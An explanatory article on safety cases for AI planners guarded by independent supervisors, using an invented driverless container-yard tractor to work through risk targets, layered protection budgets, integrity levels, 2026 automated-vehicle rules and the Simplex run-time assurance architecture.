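# Safety cases for AI planners tested in simulation and guarded by independent supervisors

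## What a safety case is and what the three kinds of protection do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers of aircraft, railways, medical devices and defence software write them, usually for a regulator who decides whether the system may operate. AI developers have begun to write them too, including for systems that plan their own actions, such as driverless vehicles, robots and software agents that operate computers. For these systems, the argument often combines tests in simulation, a supervisor separate from the AI that can override it, and a way to shut the system down.

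Safety cases grew out of accidents, and *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) points to two from 1988, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards, and people had not ignored the dangers, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought them through systematically. Regulators responded with safety-case regimes, in which an operator must argue that its system is safe rather than claim safety by meeting the regulator's list of requirements, as it would under a prescriptive code. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests the same arrangement for general-purpose AI, but warns that a case may cover only some of the risks and leave out important ones.

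### Claims, evidence and argument

Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, for example that a vehicle's brakes can stop it within the clear distance ahead. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the argument as usually a hierarchy, in which each claim follows from smaller claims beneath it, down to claims that evidence supports directly. In notes on the website of the research institute SRI, Rushby adds that the step from evidence to claims needs a different kind of scrutiny from the steps between claims. Whether a brake test shows what an engineer thinks it shows is a question about knowledge, while whether larger claims follow from smaller ones is a question of logic.

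Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found that their writers often neglected the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) without explaining what the pages were supposed to establish. He warns that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

The definition needs the word "acceptably" because absolute safety is out of reach, and the case has to measure the system against some notion of tolerable risk. It also needs a stated environment because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting. Kelly illustrates this by inviting the reader to argue for the safety of a house brick. British defence guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), starts the case at a project's concept stage, early enough for the argument to change the design. *A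 Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) extends the top claim over the system's whole life, which is demanding for software that its developers may retrain every few months.

### A tractor in a container yard

Suppose, as an invented example, that a port runs driverless tractors in a fenced yard. Each tractor pulls a trailer between the quay cranes and the container stacks. Few people walk in the yard, but a mechanic may cross it to reach a broken crane, or a clerk may come to check the seal on a container.

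The tractor's AI has two jobs, perception and planning. Perception turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a model of the surroundings that shows, for example, a lane, a stack and a person walking left between them. The planner, which in this tractor is a trained neural network, uses that model to choose what the tractor does next. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the model into a local model, which records where things are now, and a domain model, which describes how things move, including braking, tyre grip and human reaction times. The planner needs both to predict whether a path will still be clear in three seconds.

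A supervisor is any component separate from the planner that checks its behaviour and can override or stop it. The tractor has two, an action guard and a backup guard. The action guard is conventional software that checks each manoeuvre the planner proposes, using the planner's own picture of the yard, and vetoes any that would bring the tractor too close to something at too high a speed. The backup guard acts last. It has its own laser scanner and brake circuit, and follows a crude rule of braking if anything solid, whether a person or a pallet, lies within the stopping distance.

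A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a tractor driving toward a pedestrian. Risk is generally the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. A loaded tractor hitting a person is always severe, so the argument about the yard is mostly about frequency. Engineers have to look for hazards beyond broken parts, because parts that all work as designed can still interact dangerously, and each protection adds hazards of its own. For example, if a backup guard brakes hard for a drifting sheet of plastic, the tractor behind may run into the trailer.

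A demand on a protective layer is an occasion when the layer has to act to prevent harm. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the layer fails to act correctly when a demand occurs. A layer that faces ten demands a year with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 will fail about once a century. Both the demand rate and the pfd depend on more than the layer itself. The backup guard faces a demand when the planner and the action guard have both let the tractor keep moving towards someone, so a worse planner creates more demands. The pfd depends on the kinds of demand that occur, because a scanner that reliably detects a standing adult may miss a mechanic lying beside a trailer.

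The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including places, speeds and weather. For the tractor, that might mean inside the fence, below a set speed and out of dense fog. Something has to detect when the tractor has left those conditions. A safe state is a condition that the system can reach and stay in without unacceptable risk. In most of the yard, standing still with the brakes on is a safe state.

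### Why a learned planner resists proof

Engineers have a well-tried way to gain confidence in ordinary safety-critical software. They start from the hazards and write requirements, which state what has to happen in the world. From these they derive a specification of what the software has to do, and then they write the code. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers must then show that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any part of the code that no requirement called for does no unacceptable harm. This is laborious but possible for the backup guard's braking rule, because a reviewer can follow each branch of the program and explain why it is there.

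There is little to follow in a learned planner. Training adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the network does well on its examples, and nobody wrote a specification from which those weights could be derived. Developers hope that a network that works on the training examples will work in all similar situations, but no strong method guarantees it. Changes to an image that are invisible to people may completely change a classifier's answer. When Bloomfield and Rushby revised their report in 2025, the techniques that rule this out mathematically had worked only on relatively simple systems. They acknowledge progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge that it falls some way short of the understanding that assurance needs. Hand-written logic doesn't easily solve the problem either, because a planner that deduces its actions from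 explicit rules can reason validly from premises that nobody has checked.

Perception is even harder to assure than planning. Given a model of the yard, a conventional program can work out whether a proposed path crosses a pedestrian's, but it can't check the model itself because it has no independent knowledge of the world to compare it with. An Uber test car's model was wrong when the car hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so the tracker never established a trajectory for her. An action guard using the same model would have had no crossing pedestrian to check the car's path against. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the car's method of combining its sensors was particularly poor and that developers now use better methods,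 but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

### Trusting the AI or guarding it

One response is to make the AI component itself trustworthy, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination, and to claim credit for that in the safety case. The other is to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, some of which engineers can assure by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the trustworthiness and the dependability perspectives, and they favour the second. A year later, in a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) drew a sharper contrast between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and urged engineers to give up the first for the second. The paper does not fully support its claim that aligning opaque systems is intractable.

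Guarding works best where the guard can get the information it needs without AI. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can establish its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so it hardly matters how erratic the AI is. On a city street, a conventional sensor can report little more than that something is ahead, so the guard brakes late, or brakes unnecessarily for something like a cardboard box. The guard would need machine learning to see the street in more detail, which brings back the original difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, so they describe a spectrum between the two perspectives and say that both are needed. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task, for instance by running a shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it does not need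 sophisticated perception.

Most real cases, including the tractor's, lie somewhere between the two ends. The tractor's layout matches one that Bloomfield and Rushby consider assurable. The strong claim is about the backup guard, while the action guard, whose verdicts are only as good as the shared picture, reduces the number of demands on the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby want fewer demands mainly because emergency interventions are crude and disruptive. Fewer demands also improve safety unless the backup guard is perfect, because at the same pfd, ten times as many demands mean ten times as many misses. So even a case built around a guard relies partly on the planner, and it has to state how much and on what evidence.

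### What testing, supervision and shutdown each contribute

Simulation testing takes place before the tractor operates near people. Testers can place a simulated pedestrian between two stacks at dusk ten thousand times with nobody at risk, varying the rain and walking speed to look for combinations in which the planner fails. Adversarial simulation testing uses search or learning to find those failures instead of replaying typical situations. For perception, Rushby proposes in his SRI notes to generate scenes from a known simulated world, compare that world with the model the system builds of it, and then degrade the scenes, for instance by obscuring lane markings, until the two diverge. Developers can repair the failures they find, but they can't be sure they have found them all. Rushby had heard of one set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other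 half took 5,287. A record without failures is also limited evidence of future safety. After *n* hours without a failure and with no other information, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another *n* failure-free hours at about even. All of these results come from a simulated yard, so someone has to show how far they hold in the real one. Simulation testing also can't stop the tractor if the planner fails during operation.

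A supervisor can check the planner's action in the situation at hand, which engineers call runtime verification. This changes what the developer has to prove. The developer cannot feasibly show that the planner is safe in every situation it might meet, but may be able to show that a much smaller program makes the right check in the current one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of the guards in its worked example because the guards need more assurance than the learned sensor does, and learning could make their behaviour unverifiable. A supervisor is also limited by what it can sense. If the tractor's perception misses the mechanic, the action guard misses her too and will pass a path that runs through her. Engineers call the failure of two or more layers from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The backup guard's separate scanner removes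 this cause but may leave others. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade the cameras and the laser together. In nuclear plants, the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

Shutdown simplifies the supervisor's task. If braking to a halt is safe in nearly every case, the supervisor does not have to find the right manoeuvre among thousands. In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope while it goes on operating, and a shutdown system takes over when readings pass their safety limits. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the plant's safety goals rest on the shutdown system, even though the other two are carefully engineered and make it act less often. But shutdown depends on something detecting the need for it, and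 for a moving tractor this has to happen while there is still room to stop. Stopping can also be difficult or harmful. A complete reactor shutdown may require expert operators as well as automatic action, and a tractor that halts across the yard's fire lane, or beneath a crane that is lowering a container, is not in a safe state.

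## Writing the top claim and dividing the risk among the layers

The port must write down what its tests, guards and shutdown have to achieve together before it can decide how good each has to be. This statement is the safety case's top claim. "The tractor is safe" is too vague, because no test result could confirm or refute it. *Safety Case Templates* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written at the consultancy Adelard for a British defence laboratory, observes that top claims usually start out this vague. The writer then has to break them into smaller, more exact claims that evidence can directly support or refute.

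### What the claim has to pin down

A usable top claim for the yard might read: "With 95% confidence, a tractor running version 4 of the software, inside the fence, below its set speed and out of dense fog, will hit and kill or seriously injure a person no more than once per 100 million operating hours." This specifies the system, the domain, the harm, the rate and the confidence. The claim would seem to cover a retrained, untested planner if it left out the version number. Naming the harm tells readers that the rate excludes containers falling off trailers, which need a separate claim.

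The rate, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is easier to judge when converted to collisions per year. If the port runs 20 tractors for 5,000 hours a year each, the fleet works 100,000 hours a year, and the claim allows one such collision in a thousand years, or about one a year across a thousand ports with the same fleet.

The rate describes the yard, and the confidence is how strongly the assessor believes the claim about that rate. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability, so 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the claim is false. That 5% can matter more than the claimed rate. Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in a claimed rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but thinks the true rate could be 10⁻⁵ per hour if the claim is false. Her expected rate is then 0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is fifty times the claimed rate. A regulator therefore learns very little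 from a tiny claimed rate with no stated confidence.

### Choosing a target

Civil aviation uses an absolute rate. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which puts the tolerable rate at the familiar figure of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tolerable rate therefore depends on the size of the fleet. Twenty tractors working for 15 years accumulate only 1.5 million hours, and at 10⁻⁸ per hour the chance of a serious collision in that time is about 1.5%. By aviation's reasoning, the port doesn't need 10⁻⁹ unless the manufacturer sells thousands of the same tractor.

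A human benchmark compares the machine with the drivers it replaces. Americans suffer about 35,000 road deaths a year, or a little over 10 per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target of about a tenth of that rate, one death per billion miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, not the 4 × 10⁻⁷ printed in their report. They doubt that the public would accept this target, and cite Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. They also cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor response to the accident probably contributed.

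From this, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would match or exceed aviation's target. They call this view widely accepted, but the rules that governments agreed in 2026 do not support that claim, since they require only that the cars be as safe as a good driver.

British safety law, by contrast, generally requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, even after reaching a set rate. The port has to add each further protection unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a second scanner costs £5,000 per tractor and would halve the collision rate. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet would cause an expected 0.01 deaths in ten years, counting every serious collision as a death, so the scanners would prevent 0.005. If the port values preventing a death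 at £2 million, it would spend £100,000 for a benefit of £10,000, and could plausibly refuse. But if a £3,000 gate that stops the tractors when someone enters the crane lane would prevent as many deaths, the port would have to fit it, even though the tractors already meet their target.

Any of these targets can mislead if the claim leaves its unit unclear. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic protection systems, includes an example matrix that sorts risks into classes by frequency and severity. One tractor at 10⁻⁸ per hour has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a serious collision each year. For the loss of one life, a commonly used version of the matrix classes that risk as tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or grossly expensive. The fleet of 20 has a yearly chance of 10⁻³, which the same matrix classes as unacceptable. The yard is the same in both calculations, so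 the port has to say whether its claim covers one tractor or the fleet, and choose a matrix to suit.

### What the law asks of automated vehicles

Governments have chosen the human benchmark for driverless vehicles on public roads. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including systems that may hand control back to a person. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, call them the first global framework of this kind.

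Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human driver. It does this in a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, and must also show that its simulator is credible. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the driving system's life. Auditors examine the safety management system, and the duties extend to suppliers and software developers.

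Several other duties affect an argument built from tests, guards and shutdown. According to the Mondaq copy of the law firm's article, the framework assumes that the software will not change how it drives by learning on the road, so the planner in use remains the one the manufacturer tested. Someone must be able to disable the driving system remotely, and it must stay disabled until that person or another authority restores permission. The manufacturer must also report collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the domain, and submit safety data every year.

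The texts do not define the competent and careful driver numerically. Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as avoiding a single performance figure. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, and would not presume that any method is better than another. This lets the same rules apply to a delivery robot-van and a motorway coach, but two manufacturers can meet them with quite different rates of harm. A safety-case writer still has to choose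 a rate and argue that a competent and careful driver would do no better.

The rules' legal force depends on the country. In type-approval countries, which include the members of the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Regulation No. 185 is meant for these countries and binds those that apply it. Each of them accepts the others' approvals, so a safety case that satisfies one authority can open many markets. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July that the text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That period would run to the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit that procedure. The European Commission's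 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU.

In self-certification countries such as Canada and the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for these countries and for China, and has legal force in each country only once that country writes it into national law. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), published by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, countries that belong to the relevant treaty should start that process and give written reasons if they find they can't adopt the text. As of May 2026 the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech (2026). In July NHTSA began to revise its voluntary guidance instead, with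 safety cases among the possible chapters. China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

The drafters have also begun to find gaps in their work. Papers for an October 2026 meeting, indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, include a British list of requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Japan proposed that the group consider separate requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Such a system may have no separate representation of its surroundings for an action guard to check.

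The British government is also writing its own principles, and published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026, as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires. National Law Review lists two overriding aims: each authorised vehicle should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. Ten principles under these aims cover traffic law, control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards, adaptation to weather, predictable behaviour, safety for all, vulnerable road users, emergency services, the vehicle's limits and local conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the draft is not binding until the government finalises it.

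The British draft is more exact than the UN's wording in two ways. It requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This standard is stricter than the national accident average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it is harder to measure because accident records rarely show which drivers met those conditions. The draft would also rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any one group. Otherwise, a vehicle could achieve a low average risk by protecting its passengers very well while making cyclists less safe than before.

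A tractor that never leaves a fenced yard would probably fall outside these road rules. The port still needs a target and has chosen 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### Dividing the target among the layers

Chemical engineers use a method called layers of protection analysis to divide a target of this kind. An analyst takes one accident and one event that could start it, and estimates how often that event occurs. She lists the layers that could still prevent the accident. A layer counts only if it could prevent the accident by itself, it doesn't depend on the starting event or the other layers, and someone can check that it works. She multiplies the frequency of the starting event by the pfd of each layer to get the expected accident rate. If the result is above the target, someone has to improve a layer or add one.

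In the yard, the starting event is a plan that would drive the tractor into a person. Suppose the planner produces one in every 10,000 operating hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The action guard has a pfd of 10⁻¹, so it misses one dangerous plan in ten, and the backup guard has a pfd of 10⁻³. The expected rate of serious collisions is then:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

Across the fleet, this means ten dangerous plans a year, of which the action guard misses one. The backup guard fails to stop the tractor in one in a thousand of those missed cases, which again gives one collision in a thousand years. An analyst can also fix the target, the planner and the action guard, then work backwards to the backup guard's required pfd of 10⁻³, which gives its designers their requirement.

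The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Strictly, the last figure in the product should be the backup guard's chance of failing when the action guard has already failed, and those cases may be harder than average.

The action guard is conventional software, but it has a pfd of only 10⁻¹ because it shares the planner's picture of the yard. Even with perfect code, the guard achieves this figure only if faulty pictures cause no more than one dangerous plan in ten. A strict analyst might give the guard no credit at all because of this shared perception. The expected rate would then rise to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the backup guard would need a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to bring it back down.

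The 10⁻⁴ figure also needs evidence, since it is a claim about the AI. It depends on how often the tractor meets people and how often the planner then chooses a dangerous path. If a tractor encounters someone on foot once in ten hours, the planner may choose a dangerous path in only one encounter in a thousand. Yard records can supply the number of encounters, and simulation can test how the planner handles them. If a port opened a footpath through the yard, the extra encounters could push the tractor over its risk budget even if the software stayed the same.

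### Integrity levels and the nuclear ladder

IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. If a function has to act no more than once a year, it is in low-demand mode, and its level depends on its average probability of failure on demand (pfd). If it has to act more often or works continuously, its level depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

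| Level | Low demand: average pfd | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales reflect two ways a fault can lead to an accident. When demands are rare, technicians have time to find and repair a broken brake before anyone needs it, so the accident rate depends on the chance that the brake is broken when a demand comes. When demands are frequent, the next one comes before technicians can find and repair the fault, so nearly every dangerous fault leads to an accident. Each tractor's backup guard faces 10⁻⁵ demands per hour, or about one in 20 years, which is well within low-demand mode. The same guard on a city bus might brake every week, and pfd would then be the wrong measure.

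A pfd of exactly 10⁻³ is the lowest that level 2 covers, and anything lower reaches level 3. The level applies to the whole braking function, so the scanner, logic and brakes have to share the 10⁻³ allowance. If the brakes alone fail on one demand in 2,000, they use up half of it. The action guard's 10⁻¹ is too high to qualify for any level. Without guards, the planner would have to keep dangerous failures down to 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the border between levels 3 and 4 of the continuous scale. The guards raise its allowance to 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high for even level 1.

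To claim a level, a function must meet the standard's requirements for minimum redundancy and design process quality as well as its numerical target, and the level can be no higher than that of its weakest device. The conventionally engineered backup guard can meet these requirements far more easily than the learned planner, which is another reason to rely on the planner as little as the risk budget allows.

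The tractor's planner, action guard and backup guard correspond to the control, limitation and shutdown systems of a nuclear plant. Each system has a narrower job than the one before it and should have to act less often. The nuclear approach assigns credit differently from layers of protection analysis, because the plant's safety goals depend on shutdown. If the port followed this rule, it would treat the action guard as a way to avoid needless emergency stops and require 10⁻⁴ of the backup guard, as the strict analyst did. That costs more, but the port could then drop the action guard's 10⁻¹, the hardest guard figure to defend, from its argument.

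### The skeleton of the argument

A budget shows what each layer has to achieve, and the safety case has to connect those figures to evidence. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, provides a general pattern. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it. That context consists of the tasks the system may do alone, the domain it operates in and the scenarios it may meet there.

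Within this context, the developer first identifies hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. The developer then writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave so that those scenarios don't end in harm. The developer uses this concept to derive safety requirements for the whole system, then for its subsystems, and so on down. At every level, the developer must show that the design meets each requirement, either with evidence at that level or through more detailed requirements below. A parallel claim covers dangerous failures that the design introduces, such as a backup guard braking hard for a sheet of plastic.

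The tractor's evidence supports different parts of this pattern. Simulation results mostly support requirements on the planner, although Hawkins and colleagues also suggest simulating the scenarios so that reviewers understand them correctly. Evidence about the guards supports the requirements on them, and evidence of needless braking belongs under the failures that the design introduces. Shutdown evidence supports both the backup guard's requirement inside the domain and the claim about operation outside it. For the claim about operation outside the domain, the developer has to show that the tractor recognises the boundary and then follows a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible.

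This second place is easy to neglect because the 10⁻⁸ covers only the hours inside the domain. Suppose the tractor operates in undetected dense fog for one hour in a thousand, and that in this fog the planner produces dangerous plans a hundred times as often as usual and the backup guard misses one demand in ten. The fog adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, to the overall rate, ten times the port's entire allowance for hours inside the domain.

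The pattern also depends on how finely the developer describes the domain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "doors". A laser scanner may not detect translucent doors, so the description has to include the material. For the yard, "people" would have to cover someone lying beside a trailer. But if the description is too detailed, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

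SACE doesn't cover everything the port needs. It assumes "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, so it doesn't provide the 10⁻⁸ figure. Its top claim covers the system's whole life, but its activities end before the system enters service. It also deals with one system at a time, while the yard has 20 tractors that may have to brake behind one another.

The Adelard templates are more explicit about the steps between claims. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step, which they call blocks, and attach to each a side claim that justifies it. The port could start by making "the tractor is safe in the yard" more precise, which gives the claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A calculation block then derives that rate from the three figures in the budget, with a side claim that the layers fail independently. A substitution block replaces the claim that the backup guard is reliable enough with the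 claim that it meets its requirements, and the side claim is that those requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Another substitution block applies the planner's results in the simulated yard to the real one, with a side claim that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. Decomposition blocks divide a claim into parts, and evidence blocks connect the lowest claims to test results, code reviews and yard records.

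| Claim about the tractor | Figure | Main evidence | Side claim it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner rarely produces a dangerous plan | 10⁻⁴ per hour | Simulation tests and yard records | The simulated yard can stand in for the real one |
| The action guard blocks most dangerous plans | pfd 10⁻¹ | Code review and tests with dangerous plans | Few dangerous plans come from a faulty picture |
| The backup guard stops the tractor | pfd 10⁻³ | Design records, scanner tests and brake tests | It fails independently of the action guard |
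| The tractor stops safely when it leaves its domain | Needs its own budget | Tests of boundary detection and stopping | The place where it stops is safe |

Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but that a real case has to state and justify them. If the port left out its side claims, a reviewer would see three figures that multiply to 10⁻⁸, with no mention of independence or the simulator.

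## Designing a supervisor that is independent of the planner

The port's budget requires the backup guard to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and assumes that it fails independently of the action guard. Whether it can meet both conditions depends on when it acts and what it shares with the rest of the tractor. Even with perfect software, it will fail if it brakes too late or relies on a representation of the yard that omits the mechanic.

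### The Simplex architecture

Many designs for guarding a planner descend from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has four parts. The complex controller performs well, but nobody can prove it safe. The safe controller performs worse, or can only stop the machine, but is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

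In each short cycle, the complex controller issues a command, and the monitor works out whether the safe controller could still recover the machine if that command took effect. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the safe controller takes over until the machine meets a condition for handing control back. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent a crash.

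In the tractor, the planner is the complex controller and the backup guard contains the other three parts. The guard's scanner and logic are the monitor, its safe controller applies the brakes, and its switching rule is to brake if anything solid lies within the stopping distance. The switching rule is the hardest part to design. A rule that always chose the safe controller would be easy to verify, but the tractor would never move.

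### Why the switch must come early

A machine can be unable to avoid breaking a safety rule before it has broken one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the rule against collisions, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set of states from which a given safe controller can keep satisfying it. This smaller set is the recoverable set.

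For a vehicle heading straight for a wall, the set is easy to calculate. A vehicle at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The state is recoverable if the distance to the wall, *d*, is at least *v*²/(2*a*), so the highest recoverable speed is √(2*ad*). The set depends on the safe controller as well as on the wall. Worn brakes reduce *a*, which shrinks the set.

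The switch to the safe controller has to happen while the machine is still in a state from which that controller can prevent the harm. If the monitor checks only at intervals, waiting until the machine reaches the edge of this set of states is too late, because one bad command could carry the machine across before the next check. The monitor should therefore test the state the machine is about to enter.

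In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement around neural networks on two real machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. They approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid and calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until it fell below 0.1, which prevented the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When a hard push led the network to drive the rod towards falling, the safe controller rebalanced it.

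The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest recorded round trip through the neural network took 3.98. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should strictly have used a prediction of the next state, but they left this out to save time. The ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the omission caused no problems in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case would have to show that even the worst command could not move the system from the ellipsoid to the edge of the true recoverable set in one cycle.

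### The tractor's trigger distance

Because the tractor's safe controller only brakes, its recoverable set comes down to a distance for each speed. Suppose the tractor travels at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after an obstacle comes within the trigger distance, and then slow the tractor at 3 m/s². It covers 3 m during the delay and 6 m while braking:

6 × 0.5 + 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 3 + 6 = 9 m

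With a margin of 1 m for measurement errors, the guard has to trigger when the obstacle is 10 m away. The half-second delay includes the scanner's sweep, the logic that confirms the object is real, and the build-up of pressure in the brakes. A scanner that sweeps ten times a second can take up to 0.1 seconds of that, during which the tractor travels 0.6 m.

The table shows what happens if the delay doubles, or if a wet surface halves the braking to 1.5 m/s². The last column is for a trigger still set at 10 m.

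| Conditions | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Trigger distance needed, with margin | Result with a 10 m trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.5 s delay | 3 m | 6 m | 10 m | Stops 1 m short |
| Dry, 1 s delay | 6 m | 6 m | 13 m | Hits at 3.5 m/s |
| Wet, 0.5 s delay | 3 m | 12 m | 16 m | Hits at 3.9 m/s |
| Wet, 1 s delay | 6 m | 12 m | 19 m | Hits at 4.9 m/s |

In each of these cases, the scanner detects the person and the brakes work, but the engineers chose the wrong distance for the conditions. If the yard is wet for one hour in twenty and the guard fails on nearly every demand in those hours, its overall pfd is about 0.05, fifty times the budget.

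The port could set the trigger at 16 m in all weather, but a busy yard has many more solid objects within 16 m than within 10 m, so the tractor would make more needless stops. It could instead lower the speed limit in the wet. At 4.5 m/s the tractor covers 2.25 m during the half-second delay and 6.75 m while braking on a wet surface, so the total is again 9 m. A person or device then has to detect that the yard is wet and enforce the lower limit, and that function becomes part of the guard.

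The guard also has to allow for people moving. On a dry surface, the tractor takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 6 m/s, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in that time. If she is walking towards the tractor, the trigger distance must increase to 13.75 m. If she might step out from the side, the guard has to monitor a strip extending 3.75 m beyond each side of the tractor's path. In a lane between container stacks, that strip would include the stacks, and the tractor could never move at 6 m/s. Slowing to 2 m/s beside the stacks reduces the extra width on each side to 1.75 m.

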